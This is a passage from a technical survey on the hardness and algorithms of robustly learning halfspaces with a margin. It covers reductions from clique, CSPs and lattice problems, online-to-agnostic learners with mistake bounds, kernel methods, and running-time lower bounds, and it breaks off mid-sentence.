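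In the other direction, a good halfspace for the old set gives a good one for the new set. The learner halves the old halfspace's weights and sets v = 0.5. The copies pass only if the halved weights sum to 0.5, so none of the weights can be negative. The construction of Arora and colleagues ensures that a good halfspace with no negative weights exists whenever the error can be small.

Dividing the four examples above by 5 brings their coordinates into the required range. The halfspace (1, 3) becomes (0.125, 0.375, 0.5). Its signed scores are 0.675, 0.675, 0.85 and 0.3 on the four examples and 0.5 on the copies, so it fails only on the fourth example, as before.

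Therefore, unless NP = RP, no proper learner can achieve any constant ratio α at the exact radius 0.5 in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The result also holds for smaller radii γ, because replacing the ones in the copies with γ/(1−γ) limits v to γ and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged.

The proof works only if the appended label and the adversary cancel exactly, and with radius slack they no longer do. Suppose the learner only has to be robust at radius 0.4. The weights (0.1, 0.31, 0.59) score 0.41 on the copies and at least 0.426 on all four examples, so they make no errors. For a fixed radius, a fixed slack and a ratio α above 1, the algorithms in the next section run in polynomial time.

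### A radius that shrinks with the dimension

Slack is not enough if the radius shrinks as the dimension grows. In 2000 Shai Ben-David and Hans Ulrich Simon showed that proper learning with α = 1 is NP-hard if the running time must be polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ together. Diakonikolas and colleagues published a reduction in 2019 that shows why. It starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k vertices that are all linked to one another.

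The halfspace has one weight wᵢ for each vertex and one extra weight, which sets a unit of measurement t. Every example in the training distribution expresses an inequality that w should satisfy:

- for every pair of vertices i and j without a link, wᵢ + wⱼ < 1.1t,
- for every vertex i, wᵢ > 0.9t.

Another example makes t positive. The distribution gives this example and the examples for unlinked pairs much more probability than the vertex examples, so a good halfspace errs only on vertex examples.

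In one four-vertex graph, A, B and C are all linked to one another and D is linked only to C. Setting the weights of A, B and C to t and the weight of D to 0 violates only D's vertex inequality. Satisfying the vertex inequalities for both A and D would require w_A + w_D > 1.8t, but A and D are not linked, so their sum must stay below 1.1t. The vertices whose inequalities hold are therefore always linked to one another, and the halfspace with the fewest errors identifies the largest clique.

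Each satisfied inequality holds with at least 0.1t to spare, and this slack becomes the margin. The weight vector has ℓ2 length 1, so k equal weights are each of order 1/√k, and the margin is about 0.035/√k. A proper learner with α = 1 and ε = 0.001/n³ for a graph with n vertices would therefore solve the clique problem. If its running time were polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ, NP would equal RP.

If the graph has no clique of size k, no halfspace achieves the required error, even when the adversary cannot move the points at all. The hardness result therefore also applies to learners that only have to predict the labels of unperturbed points.

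### Larger approximation ratios

The clique reduction proves little for α above 1. In a graph with 100 vertices, finding a clique of size 10 instead of 9 lowers the number of violated vertex inequalities from 91 to 90. A learner allowed 2 percent more errors than the best halfspace does not have to find the larger clique.

Diakonikolas and colleagues used constraint satisfaction problems to rule out larger ratios. Each variable takes a value from a finite list, and each constraint allows only certain combinations of values for k variables. By the PCP theorem, a central result on the hardness of approximation, for suitable k and s it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which all constraints can hold at once from those in which at most a fraction s can.

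The reduction turns such an instance into a learning problem in which a halfspace incurs one unit of error for every value it gives to a variable. If all constraints can hold at once, one value per variable is enough. Otherwise, the halfspace has to give variables several values. Suppose each variable receives L values, and every constraint allows some combination of them. Choosing one value per variable at random then satisfies each constraint with probability at least 1/L^k. No assignment satisfies more than a fraction s of the constraints, so L must be at least (1/s)^(1/k). With k = 2 and s = 1/10,000, for example, L is at least 100. The achievable gap in error is on the order of (1/s)^(1/k)/k.

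A large gap therefore requires a small s and a small k. A PCP theorem by Irit Dinur, Prahladh Harsha and Guy Kindler makes s as small as an inverse power of the instance size, with a k that grows very slowly. It follows that, unless NP = RP, no proper learner with running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ achieves

α = (1/γ)^(1/polyloglog(1/γ)),

where polyloglog(1/γ) is some fixed power of log log(1/γ). This ratio grows faster than any power of log(1/γ) but more slowly than any fixed power of 1/γ.

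The Sliding Scale Conjecture, which Mihir Bellare and colleagues proposed in the 1990s, states that a constant k is enough for the same s. If the conjecture is true and NP ≠ RP, then for some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time proper learner achieves α = (1/γ)^c. The proof gives no value for c, and even optimistic versions of the conjecture give a very small one. The Perceptron achieves a ratio of 1/γ, which is 100 for γ = 0.01. The 2019 results leave open whether a polynomial-time proper learner could achieve √(1/γ), which is 10 for the same γ.

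### Learners that may output any classifier

These proofs all depend on recovering the solution to a hard problem from the weights of a halfspace. An improper learner may output a predictor that has no such weights. It could memorize the training list and make no errors on it even when every halfspace does, so its success would reveal nothing about cliques or constraints. Daniely thought it unlikely that anyone could prove hardness for improper learners from P ≠ NP without a breakthrough in complexity theory.

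Hardness proofs for improper learners use labels that look like coin flips. If the labels really are coin flips, no classifier can predict new ones with an error much below ½. Suppose that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this distribution from a second one, whose labels some halfspace predicts almost perfectly. An efficient learner that achieved an error much below ½ on the second distribution would distinguish the two, so no such learner exists. This proof needs an assumption that typical instances of some problem are hard, whereas NP-hardness concerns only the worst instances.

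Daniely used random K-XOR formulas, in which each variable is +1 or −1 and each constraint specifies the product of K variables, some of them negated. If the constraints are random, every assignment satisfies about half of them. The task is to distinguish random formulas from those in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − η of the constraints. Gaussian elimination does this when η = 0, but for constant η > 0 the best algorithms known at the time needed about n^(K/2) constraints for n variables. Daniely assumed that, for some constants c and η and every K, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with n^(c·√K·log K) constraints.

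Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner of any kind can guarantee an error of ½ − 1/d^c, for any c > 0. This is true even if all coordinates are ±1 and the best halfspace errs on an arbitrarily small constant fraction of examples. Earlier results for improper learners had ruled out only α = 1, so a learner with 1.001 times the minimum error was still possible.

The hardness result also holds for data with a small margin. Daniely's benchmark halfspace can have a signed score above 1 on nearly all examples, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most poly(d). By the margin identity, it then withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/poly(d) on those examples. Improper robust learning is therefore hard at these radii, even if the learner only has to predict labels on unperturbed examples. Daniely also proved a similar bound, without any assumption, for statistical query (SQ) algorithms,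 which use estimated averages over the data instead of individual examples.

### Hardness from lattices

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. Two standard lattice problems are GapSVP, deciding whether the shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or longer by a polynomial factor, and SIVP, finding a full set of independent vectors that are nearly as short as possible. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024) notes that the best known polynomial-time algorithms achieve only approximation factors that are mildly subexponential in the dimension, which is far larger than polynomial.

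Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached nearly the same conclusion as Daniely by assuming that either problem is hard in the worst case. Learning with errors (LWE) connects these problems to learning halfspaces. In LWE, each example consists of a random vector of whole numbers and its inner product with a secret vector, plus a small error, all modulo a number q. The task is to distinguish these noisy inner products from random numbers. Tiegel used a continuous version, in which the inputs are Gaussian.

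From this version one can produce points that look Gaussian in every direction but one. Along the hidden direction they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, with labels that alternate from layer to layer. To an efficient algorithm, the data look like Gaussian points with coin-flip labels. But suppose that t is the position along the hidden direction, with positive layers at −1, 0 and 1 and negative layers at −½ and ½. The polynomial

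t⁴ − (5/8)t² + 9/256

changes sign at ±¼ and ±¾, so it labels all five layers correctly. In terms of the features t² and t⁴ it is a halfspace, with weights −5/8 and 1 and constant term 9/256.

The learner does not know the hidden direction, so it uses as features all products of the n original coordinates up to the required degree. If there are d such features, n is only slightly larger than log d, and polynomial time in d is subexponential time in n. Tiegel therefore has to assume that approximating GapSVP or SIVP within polynomial factors takes more than subexponential time. The assumption must also hold for quantum computers, because the proof linking continuous LWE to lattices for these parameters uses a quantum algorithm.

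In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) showed that learning remains hard when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and only the labels are arbitrary. In their construction, the labels alternate in stripes perpendicular to a hidden direction, and the best halfspace has error of about 1/2 − ε. If LWE has no subexponential algorithm, reaching error OPT + ε takes more than polynomial time when ε is at most 1/(log d)^(½+c), for any constant c > 0. For smaller ε, their bound nearly matches the best known algorithm, which takes time d^O(1/ε²). Tiegel independently proved a similar bound. Because the best halfspace already has error near 1/2, neither result rules out a constant-factor approximation, and polynomial-time algorithms achieve one for Gaussian inputs. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic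 Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) extended the bound to halfspaces through the origin, under the same assumption.

None of these assumptions was disproved in 2026. The new algorithm for 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, so it does not contradict P ≠ NP, NP ≠ RP or Daniely's assumption about K-XOR. It also does not directly give a subexponential algorithm for LWE, because writing an LWE problem in dimension n as a 3-SAT formula requires far more than n variables.

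Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted the claim in August. They proved that the algorithm cannot solve the problem on which the claim depended, so correcting Simon's analysis would not make it work.

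In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on module lattices, including some versions of LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. The algorithm exploits the extra algebraic structure of module lattices. The hardness results for halfspaces use ordinary LWE and general lattices, which lack this structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on mainstream cryptosystems based on unstructured lattices, and no faster classical attack on those based on structured or unstructured lattices. The group added that other results in the release strengthen the theoretical basis for cryptography on unstructured lattices.

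## Algorithms whose cost is exponential only in the inverse radius

With some slack in the radius, agnostic robust learning is possible in time polynomial in the dimension for any fixed radius, though the time grows exponentially in the inverse of the radius. The simplest such algorithm, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2020, runs a learner designed for clean labels on noisy data by repeatedly guessing which examples to trust.

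### From clean labels to noisy ones

The starting point is an online learner that receives examples one at a time and keeps a weight vector w with dual norm at most 1. With radius slack ν, w fails on an example (x, y) when y(w·x) ≤ (1−ν)γ, and the learner changes w after every failure. The mistake bound M is the largest number of failures possible on any sequence of examples that some halfspace classifies with margin at least γ. The bound does not cover sequences with wrong labels, since a mislabelled example can push w in the wrong direction.

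One run of the agnostic algorithm has four steps:

1. The online learner processes a list of examples, which is empty at first, and produces w.
2. The algorithm collects all training examples on which w fails. If there are none, it outputs w.
3. Otherwise it flips a fair coin and outputs w on heads.
4. On tails it draws one of the failures at random, adds it to the list and returns to step 1. After M + 1 draws it stops and outputs its latest w.

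Most runs go wrong, so the algorithm repeats the procedure many times and keeps the halfspace that fails on the fewest training examples.

To bound the chance that a run succeeds, let w* be a halfspace with the fewest robust errors on the training set at the full radius γ. An example is bad if w* makes a robust error on it and clean otherwise. A run succeeds if it outputs a w that fails on at most (1 + δ) times the number of bad examples, which corresponds to α = 1 + δ.

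If the current w fails on more examples than that, bad examples make up less than 1/(1+δ) of the failures. A random failure is then clean with probability at least δ/(1+δ), which is at least δ/2 for δ up to 1. The coin flip allows the draw half of the time, so the run continues and adds a clean example with probability at least δ/4. If w is already good enough, the coin flip ends the run with probability ½, which is also at least δ/4.

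There are at most M + 1 rounds. With probability at least

(δ/4)^(M+1),

the run therefore never adds a bad example and never stops on a poor halfspace. Such a run has to succeed. If it did not, it would have added M + 1 clean examples, and the online learner would have failed on each of them when it was drawn. But w* classifies all clean examples with margin γ, so the online learner can fail on at most M of them.

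In the four-example data set from the previous section, w = (−1, 2) fails on (4, 1) and (2, 2). If w* is (1, 3), the bad example is (2, 2), and a random draw from these two avoids it half the time.

About 2.3·(4/δ)^(M+1) runs are enough for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Each run takes polynomial time, so the total running time depends almost entirely on M.

### Mistake bounds and the factor log d

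Diakonikolas and colleagues used an online learner by Claudio Gentile. Its mistake bound is of order (p−1)/(ν²γ²) for ℓp perturbations with finite p ≥ 2, and of order log d/(ν²γ²) for ℓ∞ perturbations. Both bounds have short proofs.

Take ℓ2 first, with inputs and weight vectors in the unit ball. The learner starts at w = 0. After a failure on (x, y) it adds νγ·yx to w, and if the result lies outside the ball it moves to the nearest point inside. Before that last move, the squared distance to w* is

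‖w* − w‖² − 2νγ·y((w* − w)·x) + ν²γ²‖x‖².

On a clean example y(w*·x) is at least γ, while y(w·x) is at most (1−ν)γ because w failed. Their difference is at least νγ, so the middle term subtracts at least 2ν²γ². The last term adds at most ν²γ². Therefore each failure lowers the squared distance by at least ν²γ², and moving back into the ball cannot raise it. The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, so M is at most 1/(ν²γ²).

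For ℓ∞ perturbations, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and each coordinate of x lies between −1 and 1. We can describe w* as a division of one unit of weight among 2d options, two for each coordinate, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The learner starts with equal shares. After a failure, it multiplies each option's share by exp(νγ·ys), where s is the option's coordinate of x multiplied by its sign, and then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

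The appropriate distance here is the relative entropy, Σ q*ᵢ ln(q*ᵢ/qᵢ), where q* holds the shares of w* and q holds the learner's. Each failure on a clean example lowers it by at least ν²γ²/2. The learner starts by giving each option a share of 1/(2d), so the initial distance is at most ln(2d), which it reaches when w* puts all its weight on one option. M is therefore at most 2·ln(2d)/(ν²γ²). The log d factor arises because the learner has to find a few important coordinates among many.

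The factor p − 1 in the bound for finite p also effectively levels off at about log d. The ℓp and ℓ∞ norms of a d-dimensional vector differ by a factor of at most d^(1/p), which is only e when p = ln d, so increasing p beyond that point barely changes the problem.

Putting the mistake bounds into the number of runs gives the running times. For a finite p ≥ 2 the time is

(1/δ)^O(p/(ν²γ²)) · poly(d/ε).

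For ℓ∞, M contains ln(2d), so the number of runs is a power of d. Using 2·ln(2d)/(ν²γ²) for M, we have

(4/δ)^M = (2d)^(2·ln(4/δ)/(ν²γ²)),

and the total time is d^O(log(1/δ)/(ν²γ²)) · poly(1/ε). Both times are polynomial in d for fixed γ, ν and δ. For finite p the degree of the polynomial does not depend on γ, but for ℓ∞ it grows like 1/γ².

A halfspace with low error on the training set must also have low error on new data. Diakonikolas and colleagues use half of the slack to ensure this. They train at radius (1−ν/2)γ and guarantee the error at radius (1−ν)γ, and the difference between the two radii allows for the sampling error. Halving the slack in training makes M four times as large.

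### The guarantee in numbers

With δ = 0.1, each run succeeds with probability at least (1/40)^(M + 1). The guarantee therefore requires about 40⁵, or 10⁸, runs for M = 4 and about 10^162 for M = 100.

The ℓ2 bound gives M = 4 only if the product of the training slack and γ is 0.5, so the adversary must be able to move points by at least half the radius of the ball that contains the data. M = 100 requires a product of 0.1, for example γ = 0.2 and a training slack of 0.5. With more typical values, such as γ = 0.1 and a total slack of 0.1, half of which goes into training, M is 40,000 and the number of runs has more than 64,000 digits.

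Part of this comes from a loose proof. The algorithm could drop the coin, test every w it computes, and keep the best. A run would then need at most M clean draws, each with probability at least 1/11, and the two figures would fall to about 15,000 and 10^104. Most draws are also more likely to be clean than in the worst case. If w fails on half of the examples and w* fails on 5 percent, at least 90 percent of w's failures are clean. The probability approaches 1/11 only as w gets close to the target. If the learner accepts twice the best possible error, every draw is clean with probability at least ½, but for M = 100 it may still need 2^100 runs, or about 10^30.

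For ℓ∞, the number of runs also grows with the dimension d. If γ and the training slack are both 0.5, it grows like d^118, so doubling the number of features multiplies it by more than 10^35. For fixed γ, the running time is polynomial in the dimension and the accuracy, but the algorithm is impractical to run with this guarantee except at very large radii.

### Earlier proper learners

*Efficient Learning of Linear Perceptrons* (Ben-David and Simon, 2000) gave the first proper learner for this problem. For every subset of up to k training examples, the learner computes the separating halfspace with the largest margin, if one exists, and it outputs the halfspace that classifies the most training examples correctly. The result is at least as good as the best halfspace with margin γ, so α = 1. Ben-David and Simon presented this guarantee as a standard that adapts to the data, because the learner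 must match the best halfspace if that halfspace stays good when its hyperplane moves slightly, but may do worse if the halfspace's success depends on points close to the hyperplane.

The original proof needed k = 1 + 4/γ⁴ (rounded up), which is 40,001 for γ = 0.1. *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan, 2010) describes the search with subsets of size 1/γ², or 100 for the same γ, because with clean labels a combination of that many examples gives an optimal halfspace. One explanation is that, by the mistake bound, an online learner that sees only clean examples ends with a w that depends on at most M of them. Trying all such subsets of m examples takes time of order m^(1/γ²), and since m has to be about 1/(ε²γ²), the total is poly(d)·(1/ε)^Õ(1/γ²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

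The online-to-agnostic algorithm also searches for a short list of clean examples, but it draws only from the examples on which the current hypothesis fails. A draw is then useful with probability at least δ/2, whereas a blind guess among m examples may be useful with probability only 1/m. This removes ε from the base of the exponential. The gain disappears when α = 1 is required. Because the number of training errors is a whole number, any δ below 1/m forces an exact optimum, and the number of runs is again m raised to a power of order 1/γ².

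In 2019 Diakonikolas and colleagues had reached a ratio of 1 + δ for ℓ2 perturbations using a different method, spectral search, which relies on the same count of clean failures. If w has more than 1 + δ times the best error, then w* has margin γ on at least a fraction δ/2 of w's failures, while w has margin at most γ/2 on them. The scores of w* and w differ by at least γ/2 on those examples, so the average squared score of w* − w over all of w's failures is at least δγ²/8.

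That limits where w* − w can point. Since every input has length at most 1, the average squared scores along any set of perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so only a few of the directions can have a large average. The algorithm finds these by computing the top eigenvectors of the failures' second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ. For some k, the first k eigenvectors capture at least kδγ²/8 of the squared length of w* − w. The algorithm adds each point of a fine grid in the space they span to w and continues from each result.

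With a correct choice in every stage, w moves steadily closer to w*. The squared distance starts at 1, so the values of k over all stages sum to at most about 8/(δγ²), or 8,000 for δ = γ = 0.1. The number of grid points is exponential in this sum, and the running time is poly(d/ε)·2^Õ(1/(δγ²)). The 2020 algorithm replaced the eigenvectors and grids with a single random example per round. Its exponent also depends on 1/δ only logarithmically. For δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, while 1/δ is 100.

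For ratios α much larger than 1, the 2019 paper gives a third proper learner, based on Chow parameters. The Chow vector of a classifier f is the average of f(x)·x over the input distribution, and its d coordinates are the Chow parameters. C. K. Chow showed in 1961 that they determine a halfspace uniquely. With a margin, approximate values are enough. If a classifier disagrees with w* on a fraction OPT + β of the inputs, at least a fraction β of the inputs are points of disagreement that lie γ or more from the hyperplane of w*. Each of these contributes at least γ to the difference between the two Chow vectors in the direction of w*, so the vectors are at least βγ apart. To reach an error of order α·OPT, the learner must therefore estimate the Chow vector of w* to within about αγ·OPT.

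With clean labels, the average of yx is the Chow vector. Wrong labels can shift this average by an amount of order OPT, which is too much by a factor of about 1/(αγ). A few wrong labels can cause a large shift only if some of the mislabeled inputs point strongly in the direction of the shift. The learner guesses such an input from the training set and then guesses the component of the Chow vector along it. If both guesses are correct, this step multiplies the squared error by 1 − (αγ)². About ln(1/(αγ))/(αγ)² such steps are enough. For γ = 0.01 and α = 10 this is about 230, compared with 1/γ² = 10,000. A random projection first reduces the number of dimensions to about log(α/ε)/γ², and the running time is then poly(d)·(1/ε)^Õ(1/(αγ)²).

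### Learners that output other classifiers

An improper learner can lower the exponent from about 1/γ² to about 1/γ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin by replacing the hard threshold of a halfspace with the smooth curve

φ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−4La)),

where a = w·x and φ(a) is the probability of predicting +1. The constant L sets how steep the curve is. With L = ln((2−ε)/ε)/(4γ), the curve is within ε/2 of 0 or 1 at every point with margin γ, so the smoothed version of w* has error at most OPT + ε/2.

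A polynomial of degree roughly L·log(L/ε) approximates this curve closely. A polynomial in w·x is a linear function of products of the coordinates of x, so the learner can look for a linear function of such products. It does not have to write them down, because the kernel

K(x, x′) = 1/(1 − ½x·x′)

computes the inner product of two inputs in the enlarged space, with products of every degree included. The learner minimizes the sum of |f(x) − y| over the training set, with labels 0 and 1, among linear functions f whose squared weight vector has length at most B. This is a convex problem with one unknown per training example.

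The cost lies in B, which has to be large enough to admit the approximating polynomial. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

B = 2L⁴ + exp(7L·ln(2L/ε) + 3)

is enough and that the learner needs on the order of B/ε² examples. For γ = ε = 0.1, L is about 7.4 and B about 10^113. They call the bound far from tight and suggest choosing B by cross-validation, which may work with much smaller values. Still, the number of examples in this guarantee is exponential in 1/γ, while the proper learners for ℓ2 need only about 1/(ε²γ²), or 10,000 here up to a constant.

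Birnbaum and Shwartz (2012), in *Learning Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, gave a learner for ratios α between 1 and 1/γ. Minimizing a convex loss already achieves α = 1/γ in polynomial time. Their learner uses time and samples of order 2^Õ(1/(αγ)), up to factors polynomial in d and 1/ε. For γ = 0.01, raising α from 1 to 10 lowers the exponent from about 100 to about 10. They also found cases in which a ratio of smaller order than 1/γ can be achieved in polynomial time.

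None of these improper learners guarantees robustness. They compete with the robust error of the best halfspace, but the guarantee for their own output covers only unperturbed points. The margin identity does not apply to polynomials, whose sign can change close to a correctly classified point. Suppose all inputs are either 0.5, with label +1, or −0.5, with label −1. The classifier sign(t) has margin 0.5. The classifier

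sign(t(t − 0.48)(t − 0.49))

also labels both inputs correctly, but it outputs −1 at t = 0.485. An adversary who can move the input by 0.015 causes an error on every positive example.

The limit B bounds how quickly the score can change, but this bound is of order √B. With B = 10^113, it rules out errors only for perturbations smaller than about 10^(−56). The learner also cannot test its output and reject it if it is fragile, because finding the worst perturbation for a high-degree polynomial is hard in general.

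Making an improper output robust takes extra steps. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives a learner that outputs a classifier with error at most O(ε) above that of the best halfspace, and with only an O(r) fraction of inputs within distance r of its decision boundary. The inputs must come from a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), the learner fits a polynomial while constraining how often random noise changes its prediction, rounds it to an almost robust classifier, and then corrects the classifier where it is still not robust.

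The table compares the guarantees for arbitrary input distributions. All rows are for ℓ2 perturbations except the two for the 2020 algorithm. Sample sizes omit constants, and the ratio in the Chow-parameter row holds up to a constant factor.

| Learner | α | Time | Samples | Proper | Robust output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and Simon, subset search | 1 | poly(d)·(1/ε)^Õ(1/γ²) | 1/(ε²γ²) | Yes | No guarantee |
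| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019, spectral search | 1 + δ | poly(d/ε)·2^Õ(1/(δγ²)) | 1/(ε²γ²) | Yes | At 0.99γ, with adjusted constants |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019, Chow parameters | Large α | poly(d)·(1/ε)^Õ(1/(αγ)²) | Õ(1/(ε²γ²)) | Yes | At 0.99γ, with adjusted constants |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020, ℓp with 2 ≤ p < ∞ | 1 + δ | (1/δ)^O(p/(ν²γ²))·poly(d/ε) | p/(ε²ν²γ²) | Yes | At (1−ν)γ |
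| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020, ℓ∞ | 1 + δ | d^O(log(1/δ)/(ν²γ²))·poly(1/ε) | log d/(ε²ν²γ²) | Yes | At (1−ν)γ |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, kernel | 1 | poly(d/ε)·2^Õ(1/γ) | poly(1/ε)·2^Õ(1/γ) | No | No guarantee |
| Birnbaum and Shwartz | Between 1 and 1/γ | poly(d/ε)·2^Õ(1/(αγ)) | poly(1/ε)·2^Õ(1/(αγ)) | No | No guarantee |

### Work since 2024

Recent progress has mostly been on related problems. One line of work replaces the adversary in the benchmark with random noise. In the smoothed model of *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2024), the learner competes with the best classifier when each input is slightly perturbed at random. As with radius slack, the learner need not match a halfspace whose accuracy depends on points near its boundary.

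A learner for the smoothed model is also a margin learner. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.04 in every coordinate changes the score of a unit vector w by about 0.04, whatever the dimension. A correctly classified point with margin 0.1 therefore crosses the hyperplane with probability about 0.6 percent, so the smoothed benchmark is at most slightly worse than the margin benchmark. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) extends the idea to inputs with coordinates ±1, where small discrete perturbations replace Gaussian noise.

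The 2024 paper used its smoothed learner to learn intersections of k halfspaces with a margin faster than the best earlier agnostic algorithm, whose running time was exponential in k. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) replaced the 1/ε in the exponent with log(1/ε), giving a running time exponential in a polynomial of log k, 1/γ and log(1/ε). For a single halfspace, this does not improve on the kernel method, because the new exponent grows like 1/γ³. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) gives an algorithm for intersections with clean labels that no statistical query algorithm can beat by more than logarithmic factors, and extends it to data that satisfy the margin only approximately. For Gaussian inputs, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) brings the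 running time for properly learning a halfspace close to the best improper running time.

These results do not give a faster robust learner for a single halfspace with arbitrary inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues left open in 2020 whether improper learners could be significantly faster than their algorithm. The kernel method has the smaller exponent for ℓ2, but turning its output into a robust classifier without assumptions about the inputs would take a new idea.

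## Running-time lower bounds after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The proper learners in the previous section take time exponential in about 1/γ². NP-hardness cannot show that this much time is necessary, because it is evidence only against polynomial-time algorithms. An NP-hard problem of size n might still be solvable in 2^√n steps. To prove that a learner needs time 2^(1/γ²) rather than, say, 2^(1/γ), researchers have to assume a lower bound on the time another problem takes. Until October 2026 they usually assumed ETH or the related Gap-ETH, but a new algorithm for 3-SAT has refuted both.

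### Assumptions about running time

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It is the hypothesis that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Trying all assignments takes 2^n steps, and the best algorithms before 2026 took about 1.31^n, which is still exponential. ETH rules out every running time of the form 2^o(n), where o(n) is a quantity whose ratio to n approaches 0 as n grows, such as n/log n or √n.

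A reduction extends the bound to other problems, but the larger its output, the weaker the resulting bound. Suppose a reduction turns a formula with n variables into a graph problem of size N = n². An algorithm that solves the graph problem in time 2^(N^0.4) would then solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.8), which would contradict ETH. An algorithm that takes time 2^√N would not contradict ETH, because it would solve 3-SAT only in time 2^n.

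Gap-ETH makes the same claim about an easier task, in which the algorithm can ignore formulas that are unsatisfiable but close to satisfiable. It states that, for some constant ζ > 0, no 2^o(n)-time algorithm can distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fraction ζ of the clauses. This gap is useful for approximation because a reduction can turn it into a gap between low and high error.

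Parameterized complexity measures running time in terms of the input size n and a second quantity k. For example, one problem is to find k vertices that together touch every edge of a graph with n vertices. An algorithm can repeatedly pick an edge that no chosen vertex touches and try adding each of its two endpoints. It makes at most k choices along each branch, so it explores at most 2^k branches and takes 2^k times a polynomial in n. Nobody knows a comparable method for finding a clique of size k. Listing all sets of k vertices takes about n^k steps. For n = 10,000 and k = 20, 2^k is about a million, while n^k is 10^80.

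*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses the assumption FPT ≠ W[1] in the form that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time F(k)·n^c, for any computable function F and any constant c. FPT is the class of problems that have algorithms with such running times, and W[1] contains the problems that reduce to clique.

Because learners draw random examples, each lower bound below needs a version of its assumption that covers randomized algorithms too.

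### Matching the best halfspace exactly

The subset search achieves α = 1, but its running time includes a power of 1/ε whose exponent grows as γ shrinks. The spectral search avoids this growth, but its α is slightly above 1. In 2019 Diakonikolas and colleagues gave evidence that no learner with α = 1 can avoid it.

The clique reduction turns a graph with n vertices into a learning problem with margin γ of about 0.035/√k, where k is the clique size, and ε = 0.001/n³. Suppose a proper learner achieves α = 1 in time f(1/γ)·poly(d, 1/ε) for some computable function f. Since 1/γ is about 29√k, f(1/γ) depends only on k, while d and 1/ε are polynomial in n. The learner would then find k-cliques in time g(k)·poly(n) for some function g, so no such learner exists if FPT ≠ W[1].

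The lower bound holds however fast f grows, so under this assumption even a learner with f(1/γ) = 2^(2^(1/γ)) is impossible. As γ shrinks, the degree of the polynomial in d or 1/ε must rise.

The same examples work against an ℓ∞ adversary. The absolute values of the weights must then sum to 1, so k equal weights are of order 1/k and the margin is of order 1/k instead of 1/√k. This does not affect the conclusion because f is arbitrary.

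### Constant ratios in ℓ2

For ratios above 1, where the clique reduction proves little, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under ETH, a proper learner with any constant ratio α takes time at least

2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))),

even if the time may also include a factor polynomial in d and 1/ε. In other words, for every constant c > 0 they ruled out the running time 2^((1/γ)^(2−c))·poly(d, 1/ε).

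The proof outline begins with the gap version of 3-SAT. The reduction uses one weight for each pair of a variable and a truth value, so an assignment to n variables selects n of the 2n weights. The intended halfspace sets each selected weight to 1/√n and the rest to zero, which gives it an ℓ2 length of 1. Each example involves only a few weights, so the intended halfspace can classify it correctly with a margin γ of order 1/√n, which makes 1/γ about √n. A learner with running time 2^((1/γ)^1.99) would therefore solve the gap problem in about 2^(n^0.995) time.

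Irit Dinur's version of the PCP theorem turns an ordinary formula of size s into one with a gap, of size s·(log s)^c for some constant c. An algorithm that solved the gap formula in time 2^(size^0.995) would therefore solve the original in 2^(s^0.995·polylog(s)) = 2^o(s) steps, which ETH rules out. The logarithmic factors are one reason for the o(1) in the bound.

A gap in 3-SAT gives a ratio only slightly above 1, so for larger constants the full proof starts from the constraint satisfaction problems described earlier.

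The lower bound nearly matches the 2^Õ(1/γ²) running time of the proper learners. It also separates proper from improper learning, because the exponent of the kernel method is only about 1/γ. At γ = 0.01, the two exponents are about 10,000 and 100, ignoring logarithms. The kernel method has no guarantee for perturbed points, but the comparison is still fair because the lower bound also covers proper learners that only have to label unperturbed points. This is because every halfspace has a high ordinary error when the original formula is far from satisfiable.

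### Random signs and the ℓ∞ bound

Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the best known learner takes time d^O(1/γ²) for fixed slack and a fixed ratio above 1, so the degree of the polynomial in d grows as γ shrinks. In 2020 Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable under Gap-ETH. For some small constant ν, no proper learner with radius slack ν and ratio 1.5 runs in time

f(1/γ)·d^o(1/γ²)·poly(1/ε),

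for any function f.

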